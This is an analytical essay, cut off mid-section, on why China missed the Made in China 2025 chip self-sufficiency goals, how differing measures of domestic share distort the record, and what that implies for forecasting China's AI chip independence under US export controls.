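# Made in China 2025's missed chip goals as a guide to China's AI chip independence

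## The goals of 2015 and the share China reached

In May 2015 China's cabinet, the State Council, published *Made in China 2025*, a ten-year plan to move the country's factories into more advanced products and make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. The plan covered ten sectors, from electric vehicles to medical devices. Chips came first on the list and have become the plan's best-known shortfall. Press reports usually give the goal as 70% of chips from domestic sources by 2025, but market researchers put the share that year at under 20%.

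The shortfall matters now because forecasters can use it to estimate how fast China will replace foreign AI chips with its own. AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. A common starting point for such a forecast is a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases, called the reference class. Aiming for 70% and reaching 18% would be a reason to discount China's next target heavily only if the goal and the result were measured the same way, and for chips they usually aren't.

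American policy also changed during the decade. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department cut the telecoms firm ZTE off from its American suppliers for about three months, and in May 2019 it put Huawei on a list of companies that Americans may supply only under licence. These export controls applied to single firms. Country-wide rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment began in October 2022, as Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) note in *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The ten-year plan was then in its eighth year.

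### Where the 70% comes from

The 70% figure comes from a passage of the plan about strengthening basic industry. China was to supply 40% of its own "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2020, and 70% by 2025. The passage lists aerospace, communication equipment, power generation, construction machinery, rail and household appliances among the industries that urgently need them. The plan's separate paragraph on integrated circuits calls for better design, advanced packaging and a domestic supply of key manufacturing equipment, but gives no percentage.

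A government advisory committee repeated the 70% goal in the same terms in its 2016 catalogue *工业四基发展目录*, a list of the basic parts, materials and processes that Chinese industry lacked. Its definition of core components includes electronic ones, so the category can include chips, but only as one item among many. Blaugher and colleagues likewise describe the 70% as an economy-wide requirement. The Chinese verdict on that wider goal is mixed at best. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry*, still list insufficient domestic supply of core components among the industry's weaknesses after ten years.

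Market researchers and journalists nonetheless treated the 70% as a chip goal. The research firm IC Insights did so in *China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal* (2020) and *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals for ICs* (2021), and Nikkei Asia did the same in *'Made in China' chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency*.

### What the Green Papers projected for chips

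The chip targets are in a companion document, the *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, usually known as the Green Paper (some authors call it the Green Book). The State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into a Manufacturing Superpower, which a vice premier leads, published it in October 2015. It is non-binding, but Blaugher and colleagues note that analysts treat it as semi-official because its targets are specific and senior officials publicly endorsed it.

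The committee expected China to make $48.3 billion worth of chips in 2015, enough to meet 41% of domestic demand. It expected output to rise to $85.1 billion in 2020, or 49% of demand, and to $183.7 billion in 2030, or 75%. The committee gave no share for 2025, but if output and demand each grow at a steady rate between 2020 and 2030, the share that year would be about 61%.

A revised edition, finished in 2017 and published in 2018, raised these figures. According to *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* by Kim and VerWey (2019), two staff members of the US International Trade Commission, the share for 2020 rose from 49% to 58%, and the share for 2030 from 75% to 80%. The same interpolation now gives about 68% for 2025. The familiar 70% did not originate as a chip goal, but it is close to what the government's advisers were projecting by 2017.

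It is debatable whether the 49% and 75% figures were goals. Blaugher and colleagues point out that the committee set explicit localisation and market-share targets for other sectors, but gave a baseline scenario for the size of the semiconductor industry and market. The layout of the 2015 text supports this reading. Both figures appear under the heading "Requirements", straight after forecasts of the world and Chinese markets, and are likewise worded as expectations. The "Objectives" section lists sales growth of more than 20% a year to 2020, mass production at 16 and 14 nanometres by the same date (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes), and a place in the international front rank by 2030.

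In the chapter on communications equipment, by contrast, the committee set an objective for Chinese-made chips for mobile devices to take 35% of the Chinese market by 2020 and 40% by 2025. This is a target rather than a forecast, but hardly anyone cites it. The distinction between the two is still not clear-cut. A summary chart in the roadmap lists the disputed industry-size figures under "Objectives", and Blaugher and colleagues call them goals for convenience, even after drawing the distinction themselves.

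The distinction between official targets and market forecasts matters when building a base rate. A missed official target is evidence about what Chinese industrial policy can deliver, whereas a market forecast that turns out too high may reflect little more than the forecasters' optimism.

Kim and VerWey thought the forecasters were optimistic from the start. They worked through the 2017 edition and listed what would have to hold for its numbers to add up:

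- Buyers in China would have to take every chip made there, with none left for export. In 2018 China exported $43 billion of memory chips, nearly all from foreign-owned factories.
- Output from those foreign-owned factories would have to count as Chinese.
- China's share of the world's chip purchases would have to climb from 53% in 2016 to 70% in 2030, although rising labour costs were already pushing electronics assembly towards Southeast Asia.
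- Factories in China would have to make most of the world's chips by 2027.

They called the resulting growth path "wildly optimistic" and objected that the committee had lumped all chips together. Even if the totals came true, they argued, China would almost certainly not be able to make some types entirely on its own in time. For example, they estimated that Chinese firms were five to ten years behind in graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips.

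The revision also lowered the starting share. The 2015 edition put domestic output at 41% of demand in 2015, and the 2017 edition put it at 33% in 2016. The share fell because the new edition raised the estimate of the 2015 Chinese market from $118 billion to $166 billion, not because Chinese production collapsed.

### The share that market researchers measured

Most figures for China's share originate with IC Insights and its annual McClean Report. The firm divides the value of chips made in China, including those from foreign-owned plants, by the value of chips bought there. Its own latest figures are in *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022). Its successor, TechInsights, forecast in the *McClean Report November 2025* that China would make $33.6 billion of chips that year in a market of $183.0 billion, which works out to 18.4%.

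| Year | Made in China | Bought in China | Share | Share from Chinese-owned firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | – | 10.2% | – | IC Insights |
| 2014 | – | – | 15.1% | – | IC Insights |
| 2019 | $19.5bn | $124.6bn | 15.7% | 6.1% | IC Insights |
| 2020 | $22.7bn | $143.4bn | 15.9% | 5.9% | IC Insights |
| 2021 | $31.2bn | $186.5bn | 16.7% | 6.6% | IC Insights |
| 2025 (forecast) | $33.6bn | $183.0bn | 18.4% | – | TechInsights |

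The last row is a forecast rather than a final count, though TechInsights made it with under six weeks of the year to run.

On these figures the share rose by 3.3 percentage points in eleven years, or 0.3 of a point a year. It had risen by almost five points in the four years before 2014. The comparison is loose, because the numbers come from separate editions and the firm may have revised its method between them, but it shows no sign that the plan sped up the share's growth. The sceptics' forecasts were, if anything, slightly too high. In January 2021 IC Insights forecast a share of 19.4% and output of $43.2 billion for 2025. TechInsights' figures are a point lower for the share and nearly $10 billion lower for output.

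China's chip output grew greatly even though its share stayed nearly flat. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese factories made 108.72 billion chips in 2015 and 484.28 billion in 2025. Much of the new capacity uses older processes, whose chips tend to be cheap. Measuring by value gives most of the weight to expensive chips, and AI processors are among the most expensive. That is a reason to prefer value to units when forecasting AI chips, although neither measure separates them from other chips.

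### Why other counts run higher

The 15% share for 2014 and the 41% share for 2015 can hardly measure the same thing. Part of the difference lies in whose factories count. IC Insights and the Green Paper both count chips by where they are made, so a Samsung or TSMC plant in China adds to the Chinese total. Counting only Chinese-owned firms lowers IC Insights' figure for 2020 from 15.9% to 5.9%. Kim and VerWey point out that under the Green Paper's definition, Beijing could declare the goal met even if foreign companies still made most of the chips produced in China. Counting by ownership seems the better guide to independence, because a foreign owner can hold back its best technology or be subject to its own government's export rules.

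IC Insights' method understates China's share in one respect, because it compares foundries' revenue with a market valued at full sale prices. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, makes chips designed by other companies. Its customers pay for the manufacturing and sell the finished chips for much more. Kim and VerWey cite an industry estimate that the foundry stage contributes about 45% of a chip's value, with testing, assembly and packaging adding another 10%. In 2021 IC Insights itself estimated that a significant mark-up would raise China-made chips from 7.5% to about 10% of the world market in 2025. The same correction would raise its forecast of their share of the Chinese market from 19.4% to roughly 26%.

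The Green Paper probably errs in the opposite direction, by overstating output. The committee listed separate output values for chip design and for packaging. If its industry total adds these to the factories' sales, a chip that goes through all three stages is counted more than once. The 2017 edition put output for 2016 at $65.3 billion, while IC Insights put production for 2018 at only $23.8 billion. Kim and VerWey trace the higher figure to data that probably came from China's semiconductor industry association.

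China's self-sufficiency rate also depends on how demand is defined. Many of the chips China buys are exported again inside phones and computers. Kim and VerWey cite a McKinsey estimate that non-Chinese manufacturers bought 59% of the chips sold in China in 2017. They put the country's own use at about 20% of the world market, compared with the 53.7% implied by the Green Paper. If that 20% still held in 2020, Chinese demand would have been about $79 billion, and the $22.7 billion of chips made in China that year would have covered nearly 29% of it, compared with the published figure of 15.9%. This estimate is rough because some of the chips made in China are also exported, but the choice of denominator alone can nearly double the rate.

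Recent figures are hard to compare for the same reasons. TrendForce, in *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), cites a Nikkei figure of 33% for 2024, which counts supply from Chinese companies. IC Insights put the share of Chinese-owned firms at 6.6% in 2021, and growth alone can't plausibly explain the difference. The higher figure may credit Chinese design firms with the full sale price of their chips, wherever a foundry made them, but TrendForce doesn't explain the method. Blaugher and colleagues use 16.6% for 2020 and expect about 30% from local manufacturers by the end of 2025. TechInsights' figure of 18.4% suggests that most of this apparent near doubling comes from a change in how the share is measured.

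The highest figure in the range is "about 80%", which the business school CKGSB attributes to Zhaopeng Xing, a strategist at the bank ANZ, in *Made in China 2025: Looking at a decade of China's self-sufficiency drive*. This substitution rate compares domestic production with imports, and mostly reflects success in chips of 28 nanometres and above.

Three sources give a figure of 33%, but each uses it for something different. In the 2017 Green Paper, it is the share of Chinese demand met domestically in 2016. In Nikkei's reporting, it is Chinese companies' share for 2024. In Pan and Chen's March 2026 report for Reuters, it is China's share of the world's capacity for older chips, which is not a measure of self-sufficiency.

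### How big the miss was

The committee's own chart shows the domestic share falling from 43.1% in 2011 to 40.9% in 2015. If the State Council's 40% target for 2020 is read as a chip goal, China had already met it when the plan was published by the Green Paper's figures, but missed it by 24 points by IC Insights' figures. Chinese press coverage of the plan gave another starting point, with imports supplying 80% of the country's chips.

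The usual verdict is based on a goal from one count and a result from the other. The scorecard by Blaugher and colleagues compares a goal of 50% by 2020 with an outcome of 16.6%, a miss of more than 30 points. Most of that gap existed at the outset, when China's share was 41% by the Green Paper's count and about 15% by IC Insights' count.

Comparing changes instead of levels avoids some of this problem. The committee projected a rise of eight points between 2015 and 2020, while IC Insights recorded a rise of 0.8 of a point between 2014 and 2020, a tenth of that. Proportional growth may be a fairer test because the two counts start from such different levels, and by that measure China achieved about a quarter of the projected gain. Extending the comparison to 2025, with the interpolated 61% as the projection, gives about a sixth of the projected gain in points and a little under half in proportional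 terms. China fell well short on every measure, but a forecaster told that it reached half of the projected improvement would apply a rather different discount from one told that it reached 18% against a goal of 70%.

### The new goal for 2030

In September 2026 the Chinese authorities released a new plan for electronics manufacturing up to 2030. Its top priority is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The widely reported target of 80% self-sufficiency by 2030 is a proposal from thirteen industry executives, as TrendForce reports from Nikkei. They also want stable production at 14 nanometres and a 7-nanometre production line built and tested with only Chinese equipment. The advanced nodes, which are used to make leading AI chips, begin at 7 nanometres.

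*China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency* (Manners, 2026) names two of the thirteen people behind the proposal: Chen Nanxiang, chairman of the memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and Zhao Jinrong, chairman of the equipment maker Naura. Both also co-wrote *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu et al., 2026), which has thirteen authors and is probably where the proposal originated. Ma (2026), covering that article for China Daily, describes a joint appeal by executives and research institutes for a national effort on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

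The 2017 Green Paper also projected 80% by 2030, from a base of 33% in 2016. The executives' base is 33% in 2024, by Nikkei's count. The two baselines use different definitions, so they do not prove that China's share stood still for eight years. Reaching 80% by 2030 from the 2024 base would require a gain of 47 points in six years, or nearly eight points a year.

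## The case that the missed goals predict slow progress

Forecasters who expect China to replace foreign AI chips slowly can point to its share of its own chip market, which rose only 3.3 percentage points between 2014 and 2025. The share was 15.1% in 2014, so reaching the goal of 70% by 2025 would have taken a gain of about 55 points. The actual gain was roughly 6% of that.

The simplest forecast assumes that China will achieve the same fraction of the next goal as it did of the last one. If China makes 6% of the gain that the executives propose for 2030, its share will rise from 33% to about 36%. But the 6% compares figures from two different counts. Under a consistent count, China made about a sixth of the targeted gain in percentage points, or a little under half of the targeted proportional gain. Those fractions put its 2030 share at about 41% and 54%, respectively. All three forecasts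 are far below the proposed 80%, but they differ widely.

### Why the trend line breaks down

At 0.3 of a point a year, China would need another 172 years to reach 70%. This is not a realistic forecast, partly because output and demand grow by percentages rather than by fixed amounts. TechInsights put chip output in China at $11.2 billion in 2014 and the market at $77 billion, in a yearly series reproduced by the Taipei Representative Office in Singapore (2025). From 2014 to 2025, TechInsights' figures show output growing by about 10.5% a year and the market by about 8.2%. If both rates held, output would reach 70% of the market in a little over 60 years.

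The slope also depends on the end year. In the same series, the share jumped from 18.3% in 2022 to 23.3% in 2023. A line drawn from 2014 to 2023 rises by about a percentage point a year and reaches 70% in under 50 years. But the share jumped in 2023 mainly because the market shrank from $164 billion to $135 billion, while output rose only from $30.0 billion to $31.4 billion. Demand then recovered, and the share fell back.

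Both sides of the ratio have changed sharply since. The research firm Omdia expects China's semiconductor market to grow by 92.9% in 2026, to $812 billion, according to TechNews' *2026 年中國半導體市場規模上看 8,120 億美元，記憶體市場將暴增 262.9%* (2026). Omdia defines the market more broadly than TechInsights, but growth that fast would disrupt any trend in the ratio. On the supply side, the memory maker CXMT had revenue of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 613% on a year earlier, according to Zhang's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). That is more than half of what TechInsights expected every chip factory in China to produce in the whole of 2025. CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, attributed the growth to new capacity and to higher prices during a memory shortage.

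The record is still evidence against forecasts of very fast progress. Even the 2023 increase, the largest in the TechInsights series, was smaller than the yearly gain required to meet the 2030 proposal, though the proposal uses a different count.

### How the cautious forecasts did

IC Insights published a five-year forecast of China's share almost every year, so the accuracy of a sceptical view can be checked. The earliest forecast in the table comes from IC Insights' *China IC Production Forecast to Show a Strong 15% 2018-2023 CAGR* (2019). The market sizes for 2023 and 2024 come from eeNews Europe's *Chinese progress towards chip self sufficiency will remain slow*, and the other two market sizes follow from IC Insights' own figures for share and output.

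| Published | Year forecast | Share | Output | Market | TechInsights' later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2023 | 20.5% | $47.0bn | $229bn | 23.3% ($31.4bn of $135bn) |
| 2020 | 2024 | 20.7% | $43.0bn | $208bn | – |
| 2021 | 2025 | 19.4% | $43.2bn | $223bn | 18.4% ($33.6bn of $183bn) |
| 2022 | 2026 | 21.2% | $58.2bn | $275bn | – |

The 2023 forecast was about three percentage points too low, and the 2025 forecast was one point too high. The 2024 forecast falls between TechInsights' estimates for 2023 and 2025. By comparison, the Green Paper's path implied about 61% for 2025, more than 40 points above the outcome.

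IC Insights was partly lucky. It overestimated output by half for 2023 and by more than a quarter for 2025, but it also overestimated the market, so the errors largely cancelled out. Although it was among the best-known sceptics, it expected China to speed up. The share had risen by about half a percentage point a year between 2013 and 2018, and IC Insights assumed gains of 0.7 to one point a year from then on.

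The forecasters' judgements about particular products look less reliable. In 2020 IC Insights was "extremely skeptical" that China could build a memory industry that came close to meeting its needs, even over ten years. CXMT had only just begun limited production, with a capital budget of about $1.5 billion a year, whereas Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had together spent $39.7 billion in 2019. Few people reading the forecast in 2020 would have expected CXMT's 2026 sales, though these don't refute it, because China's need for memory has also soared. AI chips are also a single product group, so a forecast that is accurate for chips overall could still be wrong about them.

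### Why chips might stay slow

People who make this argument tend to mix three claims: that China misses its official deadlines, that its progress is slow, and that money alone can't buy the capability.

The claim about deadlines is weak as a general rule. Blaugher and colleagues found that China broadly met its goals in about half of the plan's ten sectors. Some industries also progressed quickly. Chinese robot makers raised their share of the home market from 18% in 2015 to about 52% in 2024, and Chinese carbon fibre's share rose from 12.5% to over 60% in eight years. Using the whole plan as the reference class would suggest much faster progress than using chips alone.

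The case for slow progress therefore requires a reason to discount those successes, and Blaugher and colleagues give one. They argue that China fell short where a few strong foreign firms held the market, where newcomers had to invest heavily before selling anything, and where incumbents kept essential know-how to themselves. Passenger jets are the closest parallel to chips. The state-owned manufacturer COMAC delivered its first C919 in 2023, three years late, and its 13 deliveries in 2024 met 7% of domestic demand. The Chinese engine meant for the aircraft is still in trials.

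Chinese officials couldn't strike the same bargain over chips that they had struck over high-speed rail. They had made foreign train makers form joint ventures with local firms in return for access to China's market, and the foreign firms handed over their technology. But China's export factories needed foreign chips, so the government was unwilling to shut them out, and the leading chipmakers put only their less advanced plants in China.

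A lack of money does not explain the missed goals. Blaugher and colleagues put state-led investment in chips at more than $150 billion by 2024, about three times the American funding under the CHIPS and Science Act. Yet the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* contrasts decades of generous support with the 6.6% share that Chinese-owned firms had reached by 2021. The money bought capacity for older chips because China could buy the tools to make them. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, describes Chinese foundries running at full capacity and raising prices on older processes, while the gap persists in lithography, high-end metrology (measuring patterns on a wafer) and the most advanced chips.

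AI chips are in the harder category. Nvidia designs the leading ones and TSMC makes them. According to figures in the Taipei Representative Office in Singapore's report, TSMC's share of world foundry revenue rose from 55.4% in 2022 to 64.0% in 2024, while the share of the three largest Chinese foundries fell from 9.6% to 9.1%. TSMC's gross margin in 2024 was 56%, compared with 18% at SMIC, so TSMC can pay for each new generation with profits from the last.

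Chipmaking tools are another obstacle. When SMIC made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei in 2023, it used American machines bought before the October 2022 controls. It had no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns. SMIC instead used older machines and split each pattern into parts that it printed separately, which takes longer and makes defects more likely. ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, started its research in the mid-1980s and reached high-volume production only in the late 2010s. Chinese engineers can learn from published work and needn't repeat all of that research, but the time ASML took is a reason not to assume they can copy the machines quickly.

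But China's dependence on foreign tools is shrinking. Chinese machines made up roughly 35% of the tools installed at factories in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). That rise of about ten points matches the best years in robotics and is the strongest evidence against treating foreign tools as a fixed obstacle. However, a factory that can replace a third of its machines may still be unable to replace the lithography scanner.

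### From slow progress to export controls

Supporters of export controls use this history to argue that if China was already trying to replace foreign suppliers, and lacked know-how and tools rather than motivation, then denying it those things should slow it down without prompting much extra effort. Gregory Allen makes the historical part of this argument in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

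Allen's main evidence is the timing. A science plan of 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The 2015 Green Paper set targets for chipmaking tools:

- By 2020, Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nanometres.
- By 2025, they were to provide 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nanometres and to make immersion lithography machines, the type one step below EUV.
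- By 2030, China was to make its own EUV machines.

China set its chip goals before the ZTE ban of April 2018, so US controls can't have created the ambition. Allen also notes that China advanced fastest in fields such as solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no controls and foreign companies often helped. Until October 2022, chip toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan plants and fix advanced production lines, and industry sources told CSIS that the toolmakers sometimes did contract research too. The controls then cut off much of this help.

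But China's effort could have grown even though its ambition was old, and Allen's own evidence suggests that it did. He writes that Chinese leaders treated the ZTE ban as a turning point, and that Beijing told local governments to do everything in their power for the chip industry. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to the company. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. Allen accepts that the controls increased the desire to replace foreign suppliers, but he replies that desire alone isn't enough, and that China may want domestic tools more while being less able to build them.

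That reply is reasonable, but Allen's data don't settle the matter. Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen thinks the loss of foreign help may explain the slowdown. He also allows that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines, which would have temporarily cut demand for local ones. His figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, where some of the extra effort may have gone. He rejects the claims that controls always speed up the replacement of foreign suppliers and that freer exports always slow it.

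The share figures are just as ambiguous. China's share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2021, when it could still buy most foreign tools, and by about 0.4 a year from 2021 to 2025. Supporters of controls can say that China was slow even with foreign help and should be slower without it. Critics answer that Chinese buyers had little reason to try local chips while foreign ones were freely available.

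### A forecast for AI chips themselves

The most detailed sceptical forecast, Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), compares Huawei with Nvidia directly and does not use the Made in China record. McGuire takes each chip's advertised processing power from the two companies' public roadmaps and multiplies it by an assumed number of chips.

McGuire finds that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's own roadmap showed its 2026 chips performing worse than its existing Ascend 910C. He suggests that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips at 7 nanometres, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier ones, in breach of the controls.

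The number of chips China makes is harder to estimate. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire uses the top of that range as his median case and doubles it for his high case.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
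| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. The chip counts could be far off without changing the conclusion. To reach a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2027 with the chips on its roadmap, Huawei would need about 20 million of them, five times the high case. Errors in the roadmaps would matter more, because the widening gap comes mostly from what both companies said they would build. McGuire leaves out other chipmakers and real-world performance, but argues that including them would widen the American lead.

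Later estimates are lower still. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected Huawei to produce 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to testimony by David Feith that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026. The research group Epoch AI puts Huawei at around 1% of Nvidia through 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly three times to nine.

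McGuire concludes that Washington should keep its controls. He estimates that three million Nvidia H200s sold to China in 2026 would supply more computing power than the country could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. However, his percentages measure China's computing power relative to Nvidia's worldwide output, not its independence. If Chinese companies bought only Chinese AI chips, the country would be fully self-sufficient in them even if it had only a few per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

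## The case that export controls have made the old record a poor guide

For most of the plan's ten years, Chinese companies preferred foreign chips and chipmaking machines. Critics of the slow-progress forecast argue that export controls ended that preference, so a record set mostly before October 2022 is a poor guide to future progress.

### Why state money met weak demand

Paul Triolo makes this argument in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, February 2026), which relies heavily on unnamed industry sources. Triolo thinks Chinese chip factories would have kept choosing foreign machines if the controls hadn't stopped them. The government may have wanted the factories to use Chinese machines, but they had to compete at the cutting edge and the foreign ones were better. He rejects the common view that China has always pursued self-reliance aggressively.

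In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell describe the same problem among companies that use chips. Officials pressed these companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips generally performed better. Chinese toolmakers had state support from 2014, yet before the controls they held only about 10–15% of their home market.

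Weak demand also slowed learning, because toolmakers improve their machines by watching them run in factories. Before the controls, the memory maker YMTC could play American and Japanese suppliers off against each other. It now relies on Naura and AMEC, which makes etching machines. Triolo says both companies have moved from copying foreign designs to improving on them. An industry insider described the switch to him as the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

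Farm machinery is a small test of this mechanism. Blaugher and colleagues report that foreign brands still take about 80% of China's high-end market, despite subsidies for buying Chinese alternatives. The exception is cotton pickers, where Chinese models came to dominate after the United States restricted dealings with users of forced labour in Xinjiang, China's main cotton region. Losing access to foreign machines helped Chinese manufacturers more than the subsidies had, although a cotton picker is far easier to build than a lithography machine.

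On this view, the chip record up to 2022 shows what Chinese industrial policy achieves when buyers can still get foreign products. A forecaster should then start from the years after 2022, but only three of them fall within the plan, and the share of the chip market grew only slightly faster in those years.

### Private incentives and state orders

The evidence is clearer for a change in Beijing's rules than for a change in companies' preferences. The government has reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, a collection from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, describe a similar order for state-funded data centres. Since November 2025, these centres have had to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30% complete have had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

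Many companies still seem to want foreign products when they can choose. Triolo expected ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek to seek Nvidia's H200s in early 2026. Media reports that ByteDance would order about 40 billion yuan ($5.7 billion) of Huawei's Ascend chips turned out to be false. Triolo also concedes that Chinese factories remain somewhat reluctant to use domestic tools.

Beijing could have issued such orders in 2015, but it held back because its export factories needed foreign chips. The controls made the orders easier to issue, since banning a chip does less harm to Chinese companies if Washington already restricts it. The controls may therefore have mattered as much by removing a reason for Beijing to hold back as by changing what companies wanted. Duchâtel and colleagues add that Chinese analysts expect Beijing to keep its current policy even if Washington relaxes the rules.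 If the analysts are right, lifting the controls would not bring back the conditions of 2015.

Huawei has been under export controls since 2019, longer than most Chinese companies. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Huawei's Pura 70 phones contain 33 components from China and only five from abroad. But the company also reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making two million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into Huawei's Ascend processors. Losing suppliers gives a company reason both to develop domestic ones and to evade the controls.

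### What willing buyers can't supply

Even keen buyers can't buy machines that Chinese companies don't yet make in volume. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), reports that ASML has about 90% of the market for immersion lithography machines and that China's imports of chipmaking machines more than tripled between 2015 and 2023.

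The Shanghai toolmaker SMEE was supposed to complete its first 28-nanometre lithography machine in late 2022. Triolo writes that the first one reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025. SMIC is testing another company's immersion machine, and he thinks mass production of Chinese immersion machines could begin in mid-to-late 2027 if they prove reliable.

EUV machines are further off. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a prototype that generates EUV light, but Reuters suggested a machine fit for mass production would not arrive before 2030. Triolo thinks it could come sooner, but he lists many other things China would need, including precise mirrors, light-sensitive coatings and nearly flawless masks (the templates for the circuit patterns). No Chinese company is known to have a proven version of the advanced electron-beam machines that write those masks.

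China can make AI chips without the missing machines. Triolo estimates that SMIC has enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month. But SMIC's yield is poor. It reportedly gets fewer than ten working Ascend chips from a wafer that has room for about sixty. More orders would give SMIC practice and money, but not the machines that TSMC uses.

### Which sectors to compare

A second objection is that the old record comes from a single sector. Blaugher and colleagues call China's progress towards its chip targets a "poor indicator" of its gains in chipmaking capability, because the targets were unrealistic and China made dramatic gains in some segments, especially older chips. They are much less positive about advanced chips. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers met only 9.6% of domestic demand for equipment at 20 to 14 nanometres, and Blaugher and colleagues think foreign controls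 probably delayed the advanced industry further. Their report therefore supports looking beyond chips, but not the claim that the controls sped up China's progress.

Other sectors moved faster. The carmaker BYD sold 69,222 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and almost 4.3 million in 2024. Boullenois and colleagues report that the domestic share of fibre lasers, which cut and weld metal, rose from 29% in 2017 to 65% in 2021. That is nine percentage points a year, roughly the pace China would need to reach the proposed 80% for chips by 2030.

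Assessments differ on how often China succeeded. Duchâtel and colleagues state that chips are the only one of the ten priority areas in which China missed the government's targets, but few other assessments agree. Blaugher and colleagues summarise several of the other assessments, including those by the South China Morning Post, the news site Wire China, the EU Chamber of Commerce in China and the office of former senator Marco Rubio.

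| Assessment | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duchâtel and colleagues | Sectors that met the government's targets | 9 of 10 |
| Rubio's office | Sectors with global leadership or substantial progress | All but one |
| South China Morning Post | More than 260 individual targets | 86% met |
| Wire China | Sectors judged a success | 6 |
| Blaugher and colleagues | Sectors that broadly met their goals | About half |
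| EU Chamber of Commerce | Sectors with technological leadership | 3 of 10 |
| Boullenois and colleagues | Targets for Chinese companies' market share | 2 of 13 fully met |

The strictest test counts only products made by Chinese companies, so it comes closest to measuring independence. By this test, Boullenois and colleagues rate two targets as fully met (electric vehicles and power equipment), five as partly achieved and five as missed, and leave one unrated. They do not rate chips, for which they found no explicit self-sufficiency target. Falling short is the normal result by this test, so the chip shortfall isn't exceptional. But China missed some targets despite rapid growth, as in industrial robots, so the success rate is a poor measure of how fast it progressed.

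Even the electric-vehicle figures conflict. Blaugher and colleagues calculate that Chinese brands had about 91% of the home market in 2024, while Boullenois and colleagues put Chinese carmakers' share at almost 52% in 2023. One year's growth can't plausibly explain the gap.

Sceptics reply that chips are more like airliners than electric vehicles. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese companies advanced most where an industry needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support), or was too new to have an established world leader. Electric vehicles met all three conditions. AI chips meet the first two but not the third, because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are well established.

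Airliners also have the first two advantages, including state-owned airlines as customers, but these haven't been enough to end China's reliance on foreign suppliers. Foreign companies made up 86% of the suppliers of the C919's avionics (its electronic systems) in 2020 and still 72% in 2024. An Ascend chip that SMIC prints on Dutch machines is likewise only partly Chinese.

The aviation comparison is also weak, because COMAC could keep buying American and European parts. Its record therefore doesn't show what Chinese manufacturers do when foreign suppliers have to leave. Neither electric cars nor airliners combine strong foreign incumbents with a cut-off of foreign supply. Cotton pickers do, but they are a weak basis for a forecast.

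### Memory chips and the national total

The third objection is that a single figure for all chips can hide a part of the industry that is growing quickly. China relied entirely on foreign companies for memory chips in 2015, according to Boullenois and colleagues. By 2022 it produced around 10–15% of what it needed, although its share of the whole chip market had risen by only a few percentage points.

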